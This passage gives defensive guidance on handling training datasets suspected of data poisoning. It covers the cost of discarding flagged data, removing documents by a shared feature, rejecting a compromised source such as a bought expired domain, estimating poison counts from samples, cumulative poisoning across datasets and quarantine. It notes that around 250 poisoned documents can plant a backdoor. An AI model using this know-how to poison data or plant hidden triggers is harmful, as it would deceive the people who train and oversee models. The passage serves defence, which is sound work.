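Suppose a dataset cost $1 million to collect, and a filter flags 5.4% of its documents, nearly all of them clean. Discarding them loses about $54,000 worth of data. If there is a 5% chance that the flagged documents contain enough poison to plant a backdoor that would cost $10 million, keeping them has an expected cost of $500,000. Discarding them is cheaper if that chance is above about 0.5%.

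Discarding the flagged documents is harder to justify if most of them share something the model needs, such as a language or programming subject, because the model could become much weaker in it. The owner can check for this before discarding anything, and replace the lost documents from another source.

Removing only part of a dataset is reasonable when tracing finds a feature that all the poisoned documents share and that the attacker couldn't easily vary. For example, if they all contain the attacker's web address, the owner can remove the documents with that address.

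The owner should reject a whole data source if an attacker could have changed any part of it and the owner can't tell which parts changed. For example, if an attacker bought an expired web domain that hosts part of a dataset, the owner should reject every file downloaded from it since the purchase, even if only a few look suspicious. The owner can keep files whose hashes match those recorded before the purchase.

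A random sample can also show that removing only the known poisoned documents is too risky. Suppose the owner reads 10,000 documents from a source of one million and finds two poisoned ones. The best estimate is 200 in the whole source, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24 to 720. Since 250 poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, the source could contain too few or almost three times that number. Removing the two known documents would hardly change that risk.

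A dataset with too few poisoned documents to plant a backdoor by itself can still help plant one when combined with others. If one dataset contains 100 poisoned documents and another contains 150 with the same trigger, a model trained on both learns from 250. A limit on poisoned documents therefore has to apply to the total across all the data in a training run.

While the investigation continues, the owner can quarantine the dataset, keeping it out of new training runs without deleting it. Investigators may need the poisoned examples to identify the trigger and to test whether existing models learned from them. Quarantine is also a sensible response to a weak warning, since the only harm is a delay if the data turns out to be clean.

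Models trained on a rejected dataset may have no backdoor, so the owner doesn't automatically have to discard them. The owner should list these models, test each for the suspected trigger and target behaviour, and apply the replacement rule to each result.
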